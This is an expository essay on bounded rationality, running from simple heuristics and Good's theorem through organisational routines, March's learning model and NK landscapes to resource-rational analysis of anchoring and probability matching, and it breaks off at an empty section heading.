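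Suppose a baker has two shops, which sell 52 and 48 loaves on an average day, but she doesn't know these averages. Daily sales at each shop have a standard deviation of 10 loaves, so the noise is 10², or 100. She can forecast each shop's sales from its own past average, which is unbiased. Or she can treat the shops as the same and use the average of both. That forecast will be off by two loaves on average, but it uses twice as much data, so its variance is half as large.

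| Forecast | Error after 4 days of sales | Error after 40 days of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Each shop's own average | 0 + 25 + 100 = 125 | 0 + 2.5 + 100 = 102.5 |
| Average of both shops | 4 + 12.5 + 100 = 116.5 | 4 + 1.25 + 100 = 105.25 |

For the first twelve days, the baker does better with a rule she may well know is false. The result also depends on how similar the shops are. If they sold 60 and 40 loaves, the squared bias would be 100, and after four days the error would be 212.5 if she treated them as the same and 125 if she treated them separately.

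Take-the-best is biased in the same way, since it ignores how the cues overlap. But it has to learn only the order of the cues, and a small sample is often enough to get that order roughly right, even when regression weights estimated from it would be badly wrong. Gigerenzer (2018) accuses behavioural economists of treating departures from rational choice theory as flaws in the mind when the flaw may be in the theory. The baker's case partly supports him, because her forecast is better even though she ignores the difference between her shops, which a psychologist might count as an error.

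### Portfolios and influenza

An investor who knew the average return of every asset, and how the returns vary together, could calculate the best mix for any level of risk. In practice she has to estimate these figures, which means 350 estimates for 25 assets (25 averages, 25 variances and 300 covariances) and 1,325 for 50 assets. She could also skip the estimates and put the same amount into each asset.

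In "Optimal Versus Naive Diversification" (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared dividing money equally among assets with fourteen optimising models on seven sets of data. None of the models consistently had a better Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. In a set of eleven American stock portfolios, the standard optimising method would have had a monthly ratio of 0.38 if the investor had known the figures for the whole period in advance. When she had to estimate them from past returns, its ratio was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for equal shares. DeMiguel and his colleagues calculated that, with returns like those on the American stock market, the method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares for 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50, and the market would have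 to stay the same throughout.

Defenders of optimisation answer that the method was given poor inputs. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued in 2010 that estimates from a few years of returns are often implausible, and that optimised portfolios beat equal shares when the investor uses longer records or even rough but sensible assumptions. An investor who splits money equally also depends on whoever chose the list of assets.

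A simple rule has also predicted flu better than a complex model. In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used people's web searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Its engineers had chosen 45 search terms from 50 million. The system missed the swine flu outbreak of spring 2009 and, after they revised it, overestimated flu for most of the period from 2011 to 2013. In *Transparent Modeling of Influenza Incidence*, Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and colleagues (2022) compared it with a forecast based only on the share of visits in the most recent week. Between 2007 and 2015, Google's estimates were off by an average of 0.38 percentage points and the simpler forecast by 0.20. When flu patterns change, the latest week's figure already reflects the change, while a model built on earlier years may not.

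The searches still contained useful information, but Google's model used it badly. In 2014, David Lazer and colleagues showed that, over the period they tested, forecasts from older official figures alone were off by 0.31 points and Google's estimates by 0.49, while a forecast combining the two was off by only 0.23.

### Good's theorem on free information

I. J. Good had proved in 1967 that an ideal agent never expects to do worse by looking at free information. Suppose the agent can choose an act *a* now, or first observe some evidence *e*:

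$$\max_a \sum_e P(e)\,E[u(a)\mid e] \;\le\; \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a E[u(a)\mid e]$$

On the left, the agent has to pick the same act for all possible results, while on the right it can pick the best act for each one. It cannot do worse on the right, because it can still pick the same act every time.

The firm that could stake €10 million on a fair coin to win €20 million expected to gain €5 million. If it first gets a free tip that is right 70% of the time, the bet is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = €11 million after a favourable tip. After an unfavourable one it is worth −€1 million, so the firm stays out. The two tips are equally likely, so the firm now expects €5.5 million. If the tip is right only 60% of the time, the bet is still worth €2 million after an unfavourable tip, so the firm bets either way and still expects €5 million.

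But the expected gain is calculated from the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. If the firm believes that the tip is right 70% of the time but the tipster is guessing, it passes up half its good bets and gains only 2.5 on average, half the profit it would have made without the free tip. The proof also assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and that using the information takes no effort. Less information can therefore be better for an agent with a wrong model or a method that can't use the information properly, but an ideal agent with two bakeries would not treat them as the same.

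Neural noise can also prevent a person from using all the evidence. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, found that people comparing streams of numbers partly ignore whichever option is behind at each moment. This can make their choices intransitive, but it also makes them more accurate because it protects the comparison from noise that enters late in the process.

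In "Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors" (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love applied Good's principle to the heuristics themselves. Bayesian regression begins with a prior, which is a belief about the weights before seeing the data. One such prior is that each cue points in a known direction and that the weights are similar. The stronger this prior is, the less the data can make the weights differ. In the limit all the weights are equal, and the model is tallying. A different prior, which makes the model ignore how the cues overlap, leads to take-the-best in the limit. With a very weak prior, both models become ordinary regression.

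In all their simulations, some strength between the two extremes predicted best. The baker's shops show why. After four days, she can do better than either of her rules by starting from the average of both shops and moving a quarter of the way towards each shop's own average, which reduces the error to 115.5. After forty days, she should move three-quarters of the way, which gives an error of 102.2. Parpart and her colleagues conclude that heuristics predict well because their built-in assumptions are roughly true of the environment, and that it is better to give information less weight than to discard it.

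This is a serious correction to the slogan that less is more, but it only partly restores the case for the ideal. In the first case, the best compromise beats the cruder of the baker's rules by just one unit of error. To work out the right fraction, she would have to know how much her shops differ. She can estimate the fraction from past sales, as long as the shops keep differing as they did before. Researchers who see heuristics as the best use of limited computation would add that the calculation itself uses some of that computation.

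### When a heuristic fits its environment

For some environments, mathematicians can say in advance that a heuristic will do well. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage showed that take-the-best makes the same choices as a weighted sum of yes-or-no cues if each weight is larger than the sum of all the later ones. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, the last three add up to only 7, so those cues can never outweigh the first. If the weights are 5, 4, 3 and 2, later cues can together outweigh an earlier one, and take-the-best will sometimes make the wrong choice. When one option is at least as good as the other on every cue and better on some, any sensible way of weighing the cues leads to the same choice.

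In 2013, Özgür Şimşek looked for such conditions in 51 real data sets and found them common. This helps explain why simple rules do so well in contests. It also makes the contests less informative than they seem, because the rules give different answers to only some of the questions.

Explaining how people come to use the right heuristic is harder. The baker needs to know whether her shops are alike, and the investor needs to know whether next year's returns will resemble the past. In "Statistical Foundations of Ecological Rationality" (2020), Henry Brighton accepts that nobody can establish which rule is optimal under such uncertainty. He proposes comparing rules by how well they predict, which requires only some cases that were not used to fit them. The comparison holds for later cases as long as they resemble the ones in the test.

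People seem able to learn which rule earns more. Arndt Bröder found in 2000 that more people used take-the-best when they had to pay for each cue, which is when a rule that stops early saves the most money. In 2006 he and Stefanie Schiffer had people pick shares in an imaginary stock market, where either take-the-best or a rule that weighed all the cues earned more. Most people adapted reasonably well to the market they started in. When the researchers changed the market so that the other rule earned more, people tended to stay with the rule they had learned.

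## Routines and search in changing environments, 1982–1997

Firms hold on to familiar rules too. A theorist who assumes firms are maximisers has to treat this as a shortfall and look for its cause. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) instead began with what firms already do, and called their regular patterns of action *routines*. Routines include how staff price a coat or hire a clerk, and how managers decide how much to spend on research.

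### Skills, memory and search

In Nelson and Winter's account, a routine is to a firm roughly what a skill is to a person. Someone who can ride a bicycle usually can't explain how she keeps her balance. Much of what people know when they carry out a routine is likewise *tacit*, meaning they can't fully put it into words. A firm retains this knowledge by using it. Each employee knows her own part and recognises the order or remark that is her cue to begin, and nobody has to know the whole. The firm's memory therefore consists largely of its routines, which makes them durable and hard for a rival to copy.

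Routines also last because they prevent open conflict. Workers and managers who disagree about the pace of work may settle on a customary pace, and anyone who changes it reopens the dispute. Nelson and Winter called this aspect of a routine a truce. Cyert and March had earlier found similar unresolved conflicts among a firm's departments.

Managers start looking for a new routine when results are poor, as in Cyert and March's problemistic search. The outcome of this search depends partly on luck, and Nelson and Winter compared it to genetic mutation. Firms that earn more can expand, so their routines govern a larger share of the industry even if no firm changes what it does. This process can work even if no firm has the best possible routine. Winter had attacked the as-if argument for assuming that such a routine existed.

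### A growing economy without maximisers

Economists usually explained economic growth with models of maximising firms. Nelson and Winter wanted to show that routines, search and selection could explain the same facts, so they tried to match Robert Solow's figures for the American economy from 1909 to 1949.

Each firm in their simulation has a technique, which fixes how much labour and capital it needs per unit of output. A firm keeps its technique if it earns at least 16% on its capital. Otherwise it looks for another, either close to its own or among those its competitors use, and switches only if the new technique would be more profitable at current wages. Firms then invest out of their profits.

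If a unit of output sells for 1, the wage is *w*, and the technique needs *l* units of labour and *k* units of capital, the return on capital is (1 − *wl*)/*k*. The table compares two hypothetical techniques.

| Wage | Old technique (1 unit of labour, 2 of capital) | New technique (0.8 of labour, 2.5 of capital) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 24% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 17.6% |

At a wage of 0.6 the new technique is already slightly better, but a firm earning 20% isn't looking for a new technique. When the wage reaches 0.7, the firm earns less than 16% and starts to search. If it finds the new technique, it replaces some labour with capital, as a maximiser would have done earlier.

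In the simulated economies, wages, output per worker and capital per worker rose broadly as they had in Solow's figures. Nelson and Winter then fitted a standard production function to the results, and it fitted very well. Economists normally read this function as describing the set of techniques from which maximising firms choose, but none of the simulated firms had chosen from such a set.

This is good evidence that economists cannot infer maximisation from the fit of a production function. It is much weaker evidence for Nelson and Winter's theory, since they started the simulation from conditions like those of 1909, and Solow's model already matched the same figures. But their approach raises questions that a model with one representative firm cannot address. In other simulations in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, concentration tended to grow less when firms searched mainly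 by imitating one another instead of innovating, and industries tended to become more concentrated when technology changed rapidly.

### When an extra response does harm

In "The Origin of Predictable Behavior" (1983), the economist Ronald Heiner argued that uncertainty can favour less varied behaviour, because an agent that often misjudges the situation may do better with fewer responses. It seems more natural that people form habits in settled conditions and need more varied behaviour when conditions change. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had earlier proposed, as a law, that an agent can keep its results steady only if its actions are at least as varied as the disturbances it faces.

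Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, sets out the argument in a few symbols. Let *π* be the probability that the moment is right for a certain action. The agent takes the action with probability *r* when the moment is right and with probability *w* when it is wrong. It gains *g* in the first case and loses *ℓ* in the second. Adding the action to its repertoire pays if *πrg* is greater than (1 − *π*)*wℓ*, which is the same as

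$$\frac{r}{w} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\ell}{g}$$

The left side measures how reliably the agent uses the action, and the right side is the minimum reliability required. Heiner called this the *reliability condition*.

Suppose the owner of a roadside café can bake a double batch when she expects a coach party. Coaches stop one day in ten. A double batch earns an extra €200 on those days and wastes €50 of food on any other day. The right side is therefore 9 × ¼, or 2.25. If she bakes double on 60% of coach days and 20% of other days, her reliability is 3, and the practice earns her an average of €3 a day. If the traffic becomes more erratic and her figures change to 50% and 30%, her reliability drops to 1.67 and she loses an average of €3.50 a day. She should then bake the ordinary batch every morning, although that will be a mistake one morning in ten. The rarer the coaches are, the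 more reliable she has to be; if they came one day in a hundred, she would need a reliability of nearly 25.

An ideal agent would never need to give up an option, because it would know how often its hunches were wrong and ignore them when they were not worth following. This is why Good could prove that free information never lowers such an agent's expected payoff. The café owner, by contrast, keeps acting on her hunches as long as she allows herself to. But Heiner's condition is an expected-value calculation, and applying it deliberately requires knowing all five quantities. Langlois points out that Heiner's argument relies on background selection, in which people with too many unreliable responses do worse and then either lose ground or copy others. He adds that the usual cautions about such selection stories apply.

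The conclusion also depends on how the environment becomes more uncertain. Heiner assumed that reliability falls as the environment changes faster. But if coaches also began to stop one day in four, the café owner would need a ratio of only 0.75, and baking double on her poorer hunches would earn her €13.75 a day. Change can therefore enlarge a repertoire if it makes an action appropriate more often.

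Langlois reconciles Heiner's view with the older one using a game. One player picks one of three actions, and the second earns 3 if she matches it and nothing if she doesn't. She also has a fourth action that always earns 2. If the first player always picks action 1, she always plays 1. If he varies his choice and she predicts it 80% of the time, she earns 2.4 on average by following her predictions. If she is right less than two-thirds of the time, she earns more by always playing the fourth action. Her behaviour is perfectly predictable both when she always plays action 1 and when she always plays the fourth action, but the first is a specialised action that earns 3 and the fourth is a general one that earns 2. Langlois infers that volatile conditions favour general actions over specialised ones and so reduce the division of labour.

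Luigi Marengo found a similar pattern in a 1992 simulation of a firm. *The formalization of organizational capabilities and learning* (Dosi, Faillo and colleagues, 2017) describes the simulation, in which a manager and two workshops had to work out which product customers wanted and coordinate to make it. When demand followed a regular cycle, the firm did best if the workshops watched the market themselves. When demand changed often and unpredictably, the workshops' attempts to follow it upset the coordination. They then did better by relying on the manager's message, and the firm needed a stable routine that gave satisfactory results on average.

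### How two card players form a routine

Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, had pairs of people play a card game repeatedly to watch routines form. Egidi (1994), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, gives the game's full rules and reports a replication in which 32 pairs each played 40 deals.

The game uses the two, three and four of one red suit and one black suit. Two players each hold one card. The other four lie on the board, two face down and two face up, and one of the face-up positions is the target. The players have to get the red two onto the target. On each turn, a player swaps the card in hand for one on the board, or passes. One player, Colorkeeper, may swap with the target only if the colour there stays the same, and the other, Numberkeeper, only if the number does. Neither sees the other's card. The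 players are paid jointly and earn more if they finish faster, so both gain from cooperating.

If the black four is on the target, two obvious routes lead to the red two. Numberkeeper can replace the black four with the red four, and Colorkeeper can then replace that with the red two. Or Colorkeeper can put down the black two, and Numberkeeper can then replace that with the red two. Which route is faster depends on the deal. The table shows the fewest moves each route takes in two deals, with Colorkeeper moving first.

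| Colorkeeper holds | Numberkeeper holds | Other face-up card | Moves through the red four | Moves through the black two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red two | Red four | Black two | 3 | 4 |
| Black two | Red two | Red four | 5 | 2 |

Cohen and Bacdayan's pairs of players developed interlocking patterns, in which one player's move prompted the other's. Cohen and Bacdayan argue that each player stored her part in *procedural memory*, the kind people use for skills and habits, which works fairly automatically and is hard to put into words. Egidi adds that there were too many deals for anyone to memorise a sequence of moves for each. In his view, players learned a few rules of the form "if this card is showing, do that" and rebuilt the sequence each time. They tried only a small fraction of the possible rules, and neither player in a pair knew everything a supervisor would have needed to plan the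 best play for both.

Cohen and Bacdayan warn that people can automatically carry a routine over to situations it does not suit. Egidi and Narduzzo, in *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*, tested this with players who were not allowed to talk. They trained one group on deals that favoured one route and a second group on deals that favoured the other, then gave both the same deals. Many pairs kept to the route they had practised even where the other was shorter. Because the researchers had assigned the training, the players' different histories must explain why the groups played differently. An extra move or two was a small loss, though, and partners who switched routes without talking risked confusing each other.

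### Learning that removes its own source

James March gave a more general reason why organisations stick to what they know. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) distinguished *exploitation*, refining and using what an organisation can already do, from *exploration*, trying things whose value it does not yet know. An organisation needs both, but exploitation usually brings benefits sooner and more reliably. Practice also makes people better at their present methods, so an untried method looks worse even if it would be better in the end. March concluded that learning from experience can be effective in the short run but "self-destructive in the long run".

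He built a small model to show how this happens. The world consists of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. An organisation has 50 members, and each begins with a random view of every fact, which can be 1, −1 or none. On average, a member starts out right about ten facts and wrong about ten. The organisation also has a code, which is the set of beliefs built into its procedures and training. The code is blank at first.

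Members then adopt the code's beliefs, and the code changes in response to theirs. Wherever the code contains a view that a member does not share, the member adopts it with probability *p*₁ in each period. To update the code, March picks out the members who are right about more facts than the code is. Where most of them disagree with it, the code changes to their view with probability

$$1-(1-p_2)^k$$

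where *k* is the number of them who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. With *p*₂ = 0.5 and a majority of three, the chance is 87.5%.

March ran each version of the model 80 times. Knowledge ended up highest when the code changed quickly (high *p*₂) and the members adopted it slowly (low *p*₁). A member who adopts the code usually gains, because the code is right more often than the average member. But the code can improve only if some members disagree with it. If newcomers conform quickly, their correct but unusual beliefs disappear before anyone has used them. Eventually members agree with the code on everything, including its errors, and learning stops.

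March then let the facts change. Suppose everyone agrees with a code that is right about 90% of the facts, and every fact has a 2% chance of reversing each period. Because nobody disagrees, nobody notices the changes, and after twenty periods the code is right about only 68% of the facts. March found that an organisation can keep up if newcomers replace some of its members. The newcomers typically know less than the people they replace, but what they know differs from the code.

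None of the members ever observes the facts directly. According to *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later paper built on March's simulation, one of his most important insights is that an organised group can learn where its members could not learn alone. But March's procedure finds the better-informed members by comparing their beliefs with the truth. Managers would have to identify them by their results, and in the conditions that concerned Alchian, where luck has a large effect on results, they might promote the wrong people.

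### Firms on a rugged landscape

The facts in March's model are independent of one another, so an organisation could correct its errors one at a time if it knew what they were. In *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997), Levinthal studied firms whose choices interact. He adapted the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman had developed to study the evolution of organisms with many genes.

*N* is the number of attributes a firm has, such as policies it may or may not follow, and *K* is the number of other attributes that affect how much each one contributes. If *x*ᵢ is 0 or 1 according to the firm's choice on attribute *i*, the firm's fitness is the average contribution:

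$$F(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\big(x_i;\ K \text{ other attributes}\big)$$

The program draws each contribution at random between 0 and 1. If *K* is 0, an attribute's contribution does not depend on the others, and a firm can find the best form by improving one attribute at a time. If *K* is greater than 0, changing one attribute can alter the contributions of others, so a choice that is good for one firm may be bad for another.

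Here is an invented landscape with *N* = 3 and *K* = 2. A shop can offer self-service (0) or expert advice (1), standard goods (0) or goods made to order (1), and low prices (0) or high ones (1).

| Service, goods, prices | Contribution of each | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.70 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.40 |
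| 1, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.90 |

A discount shop (0, 0, 0) has a fitness of 0.70. Its fitness falls to 0.50 if it hires expert staff, to 0.40 if it raises its prices, and to 0.30 if it makes goods to order. The shop is on a *local peak*, because changing any one attribute lowers its fitness. Changing any two also lowers it. To reach the upmarket form (1, 1, 1), which has a fitness of 0.90, the shop has to change all three at once.

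The peak a firm reaches also depends on its history. A self-service shop that sells made-to-order goods cheaply (0, 1, 0) can improve by changing any one of its attributes. If it happens to go back to standard goods first, it becomes a discount shop and stays one. If it hires experts or raises its prices first, it goes on to reach the higher peak.

Larger landscapes can have many more peaks. When every attribute affects every other, each form's fitness is unrelated to its neighbours'. A form is a local peak if it is fitter than the *N* forms that differ from it in one attribute. The probability of this is 1/(*N* + 1), so the expected number of peaks among all 2ᴺ forms is 2ᴺ/(*N* + 1), or about 93 for ten attributes.

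Levinthal's firms mostly search by changing one attribute at a time, but they can also make "long jumps", redrawing all their attributes at random. Selection removes the least fit firms and replaces them with copies of existing firms or with new random ones. With *K* = 0, all the firms soon converge on the best form. With higher *K*, groups of firms settle on different local peaks, even if they all started out identical. Firms in one industry can therefore operate differently for a long time while having the same costs and customers. Long jumps can free a firm from a local peak, but with ten attributes a random jump has only one chance in 1,024 of landing on the best form.

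After the firms had settled, Levinthal changed their environment by redrawing the contributions of some attributes. When *K* was 0, redrawing one attribute's contributions had little effect, since a firm could adjust that attribute and leave the rest alone. When *K* was high, the same change could reshape the whole landscape, and many established firms failed.

In the shop example, suppose customers become less willing to pay for advice and craftsmanship, and the last contribution in the bottom row drops from 1.0 to 0.1. The upmarket shop's fitness falls from 0.90 to 0.60, and the discount form, still at 0.70, is now the best. But the upmarket shop's neighbours score only 0.40 or 0.50, so if it changes one thing at a time, it will stay as it is.

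For these tightly coupled firms, Levinthal found a strong association between survival and successful "reorientations", in which a firm changes many attributes together. The association is specific to successful reorientations, because a firm that changes everything at random usually ends up in a poor position on the landscape. Loosely coupled firms did not need reorientations because they could adapt step by step. Tight coupling also helped the population as a whole. It left firms spread over many peaks, so when the environment changed drastically, a few were more likely to be near a good part of the new landscape already.

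These results come from random numbers, and real managers often know which of their policies affect one another. But IBM's experience with personal computers resembles the model. Dosi, Marengo and colleagues (2015), in *A model of cognitive and operational memory of organizations in changing worlds*, retell a history by Timothy Bresnahan, Shane Greenstein and Rebecca Henderson. IBM's proprietary standards, vertical integration and after-sales service suited large mainframe computers. The company also succeeded at first in personal computers, with a business organised differently. As that business grew, its methods clashed with those of the mainframe business. The mainframe business prevailed, and IBM ultimately ended its personal computer line. IBM had the necessary skills but could not combine them in both ways at once. Bresnahan and his colleagues put more weight on the cost of sharing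 assets between the two businesses.

### Who knows the highest peak

A defender of the ideal can point out that all these researchers measured behaviour against a best answer. Levinthal knows where the highest peak is because his program generated the landscape. March counts how many of the thirty facts the code has right, and anyone who can see all six cards can work out the shortest solution to a deal. Calling a peak local also compares it with a higher one. Dosi and colleagues complain that using the term "bounded rationality" means accepting full rationality as the "underlying yardstick for comparison", but the models they build on also compare behaviour with a best answer.

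The firms in Levinthal's model do not know the highest peak, though. Each firm compares its present form with one alternative and keeps the better, so it would have behaved the same way if Levinthal had never calculated the highest peak. Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) describe agents on such landscapes as purposeful but aware of only the few opportunities within reach. The buyer in optimal search theory, by contrast, derives her stopping point from the whole distribution of offers and would act differently if she thought it had changed. Levinthal uses the highest peak as an ideal for measuring how well firms do, but he did not need it to find out which firms fail, since selection in his model depends on how firms compare with one another.

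He can measure them this way only because he fixed the list of attributes. A shock in his model changes the value of the possible forms but never adds a new one. Dosi and colleagues make the related criticism that standard NK models treat the whole landscape as if the firm controlled it, when customers and rivals determine part of it. If customers find an unforeseen use for the firm's new product, the landscape gains a dimension, and a modeller who had already computed the highest peak would have computed it for the wrong landscape.

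## Whether limited agents should approximate the ideal, 1990–2026

Levinthal used the highest peak only to measure how well his simulated firms did. Some psychologists go further: they work out the best way to behave in a given environment and predict that people will behave roughly that way. If they are right, evolution and learning have already brought people close to some ideal, though perhaps not the unbounded one.

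### Predicting people from their surroundings

The psychologist John Anderson introduced this method, called rational analysis, in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990) and applied it to forgetting, among other subjects. Searching memory takes effort, so a good memory should make the information a person is most likely to need next the easiest to recall. To estimate what people are likely to need, Anderson and Lael Schooler studied two years of *New York Times* headlines. The longer it had been since a word last appeared, the less likely it was to appear the next day, and this probability fell steeply at first and then more slowly. People's ability to recall what they have learned declines in much the same way. Anderson and Schooler could therefore account for the shape of the forgetting curve without any theory of how the brain stores memories.

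In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad (2023) quotes a later six-step summary of the method. The researcher specifies the person's goals, models the environment, makes minimal assumptions about computing limits, derives the best behaviour, compares it with the data and revises the theory.

The first two steps can change who counts as rational. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards and asked which they would turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Only the vowel and the odd number can prove the rule false, but many people pick the even number instead of the odd one. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that this choice makes sense for someone who wants to reduce uncertainty in a world where most things mentioned in rules are rare.

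Suppose that 1,000 people eat at a restaurant, ten of them have the tripe, and twenty fall ill. If the tripe made everyone who ate it ill, half of the ill diners had it. If it was harmless, only about 1% of them did. Asking one ill diner what she ate is therefore very informative. Asking a healthy diner, which corresponds to turning over the odd number, is almost useless, because she almost certainly didn't have the tripe, whether it was harmful or not.

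In *Rethinking Rationality*, Pothos and Pleskac (2022) use Oaksford and Chater's result to show that behaviour can be irrational in one framework and rational in another. But Wason's rule was about four cards on a table, so what is rare elsewhere is irrelevant to them. A habit that suits the world may still give the wrong answer in the laboratory, as with the animals that return to where food last appeared.

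Critics also objected to the third step, arguing that if people have limits, researchers should make accurate assumptions about those limits rather than minimal ones. According to Thorstad, the researchers soon accepted this objection. In 2009 Andrew Howes, Richard Lewis and Alonso Vera proposed a version of the method in which people maximise expected utility subject to the constraints of their mental machinery and the task.

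### Putting a price on thought

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned this into a general programme. Lieder (2020) took the underlying idea from bounded optimality, Russell and Subramanian's standard for programs, and applied it to human thinking. Let *H* be the set of mental strategies that a person's brain can carry out. The resource-rational strategy is

$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h\in H}\Big(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result of } h)]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost of running } h]\Big)$$

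where the expectations are taken over the situations that the person meets. The researcher solves this problem, not the person. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution and learning have brought people near the solution, so people don't have to deliberate about how long to deliberate.

A researcher following the method first describes the problem that some part of the mind solves, and what a perfect solution would be. She then proposes a class of procedures the brain might use to approximate that solution, specifies the resources each would use, and finds the one that best balances accuracy against resource use. Finally, she tests that procedure's predictions and revises her assumptions if the predictions are wrong.

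Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is anchoring. In 1974 they spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65.

Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and two colleagues explained such results in 2018 with a model of adjustment by sampling. As *Pause before action* describes it, a person repeatedly considers a small change to her current estimate. The more probable the new value seems relative to the current one, the more likely she is to accept the change. If she did this for long enough, the starting point would stop mattering. But each step takes time, and later steps achieve less than earlier ones.

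In a simplified version, the anchor is 20 points from the estimate her beliefs would eventually lead her to, and each adjustment removes a tenth of the remaining gap. She loses 1 unit for each point of error. The table shows her total loss for two different penalties per adjustment.

| Adjustments | Remaining gap | Total cost if each adjustment costs 0.5 | Total cost if each costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
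| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 7 | 9.6 | 13.1 | 16.6 |
| 14 | 4.6 | 11.6 | 18.6 |
| 28 | 1.0 | 15.0 | 29.0 |

Fourteen adjustments are best when the penalty for each adjustment is lower, and seven when it is higher. Both leave the estimate too close to the anchor, but adjusting enough to remove almost all of this bias would be worse overall.

The simplified model also reproduces both medians in the United Nations result if people were adjusting toward a target of about 34% and stopped after covering 64% of the distance, which takes roughly ten adjustments. This fit is no evidence for the model, because the model has two adjustable numbers, the target and the share of the distance covered, and only two medians to fit. Almost any pair of medians between 10 and 65 would have fitted as well, provided the group that saw the higher number gave the higher answer.

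Lieder and his colleagues therefore ran two further experiments in which they controlled what people knew and separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher, whether they had produced the anchor themselves or the experimenters had supplied it. This is much better evidence, because someone who adjusted by habit would not respond to the penalties.

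Other evidence is mixed. According to *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia*, an earlier experiment found that people whose mental resources had been depleted adjusted less, as the model predicts. But the grogginess of waking in the middle of the night, which ought to make adjusting harder, did not strengthen the anchoring effect. *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* offers a rival explanation, in which people give too much weight to what they already believe and do not stop adjusting early.

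### Can costs explain anything?

Before the term "resource rationality" was coined, critics complained that rational models could be made to fit whatever people did. In 2012, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many of them "just-so stories" because a modeller can adjust the assumed beliefs and goals after seeing the data. Resource-rational models add a penalty for thinking, which the modeller can also adjust.

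Thorstad's favourite example of an apparent error that may be rational shows how serious the problem is. Someone sees a distant tree that is 70% likely to be a pine and 30% likely to be a birch. She does best by always calling such trees pines, which makes her right 70% of the time. In many experiments, people instead match their answers to the probabilities. Here they would say "pine" about 70% of the time and be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

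A person who answers by drawing a single sample from her beliefs would match in this way. If she drew three samples and went with the majority, she would be right 61% of the time, and with five samples, 63%. Going from one sample to three adds 1.7 percentage points per extra sample. If she values the effort of drawing a sample at more than 1.7% of a right answer, but less than the 8% that the first sample gains over guessing, she should draw only one.

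The philosopher Thomas Icard put such reasoning on a more general footing in "Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis" (2018). He wanted researchers to ask first what is rational for an agent with computational limits, and then under what conditions such an agent would behave approximately as Bayesian theory prescribes. He illustrated the idea with a cost borrowed from thermodynamics. In a simple model of this kind, an agent begins with equal chances of giving each answer and pays a price *c* for each unit of information by which it shifts them. The best probability of giving answer *a*, which is worth *u*(*a*) on average, is then

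$$p(a)=\frac{e^{u(a)/c}}{\sum_b e^{u(b)/c}}$$

With a prize of 1 for a right answer, saying "pine" has an expected value of 0.7 and saying "birch" 0.3. A penalty of 0.47 makes it optimal to say "pine" 70% of the time. A lower penalty would make 90% optimal, and a higher one 55%. For any share a researcher observes between a half and one, there is a penalty that makes it optimal.

This confirms the critics' charge for a single observation, but the charge is weaker when the researcher must keep *c* fixed across observations. If the prize doubles and *c* stays at 0.47, the share of "pine" answers should rise to 84%. No positive value of *c* can explain someone who usually says "birch". David Shanks and his colleagues found in 2002 that many people learn to choose the likelier option almost every time when they have large financial incentives, regular feedback and long practice. The effect of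 incentives is consistent with a cost of thinking. The effect of practice suggests that some people who matched had not yet learned the best strategy.

Researchers can also check whether one limit explains different errors in different tasks. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (2025) describes a model in which people update their beliefs by sampling and stop early when resources are short. In the model, people who start from an experimenter's number show anchoring, while people who start from their own previous belief tend to repeat it. A modeller could estimate the stopping rule from an anchoring task and use it to predict how strongly the same people would stick to their previous beliefs in the other task.

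The defenders also argue that the alternative is worse. *Resource-rational analysis* begins from the problem that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given observation, so researchers need something to narrow the choice. Assuming that people use their resources well rules out many mechanisms, but it may also rule out the true one. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argued in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths that computational limits do not fully explain human cognitive limitations. The set *H* is especially troublesome. For example, the defence of matching assumes that a person can draw samples from her beliefs but cannot notice that pines are more common. If she can notice it, always saying "pine" is both easier and better, so the effort of sampling does not justify matching.

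### What grandmasters lose

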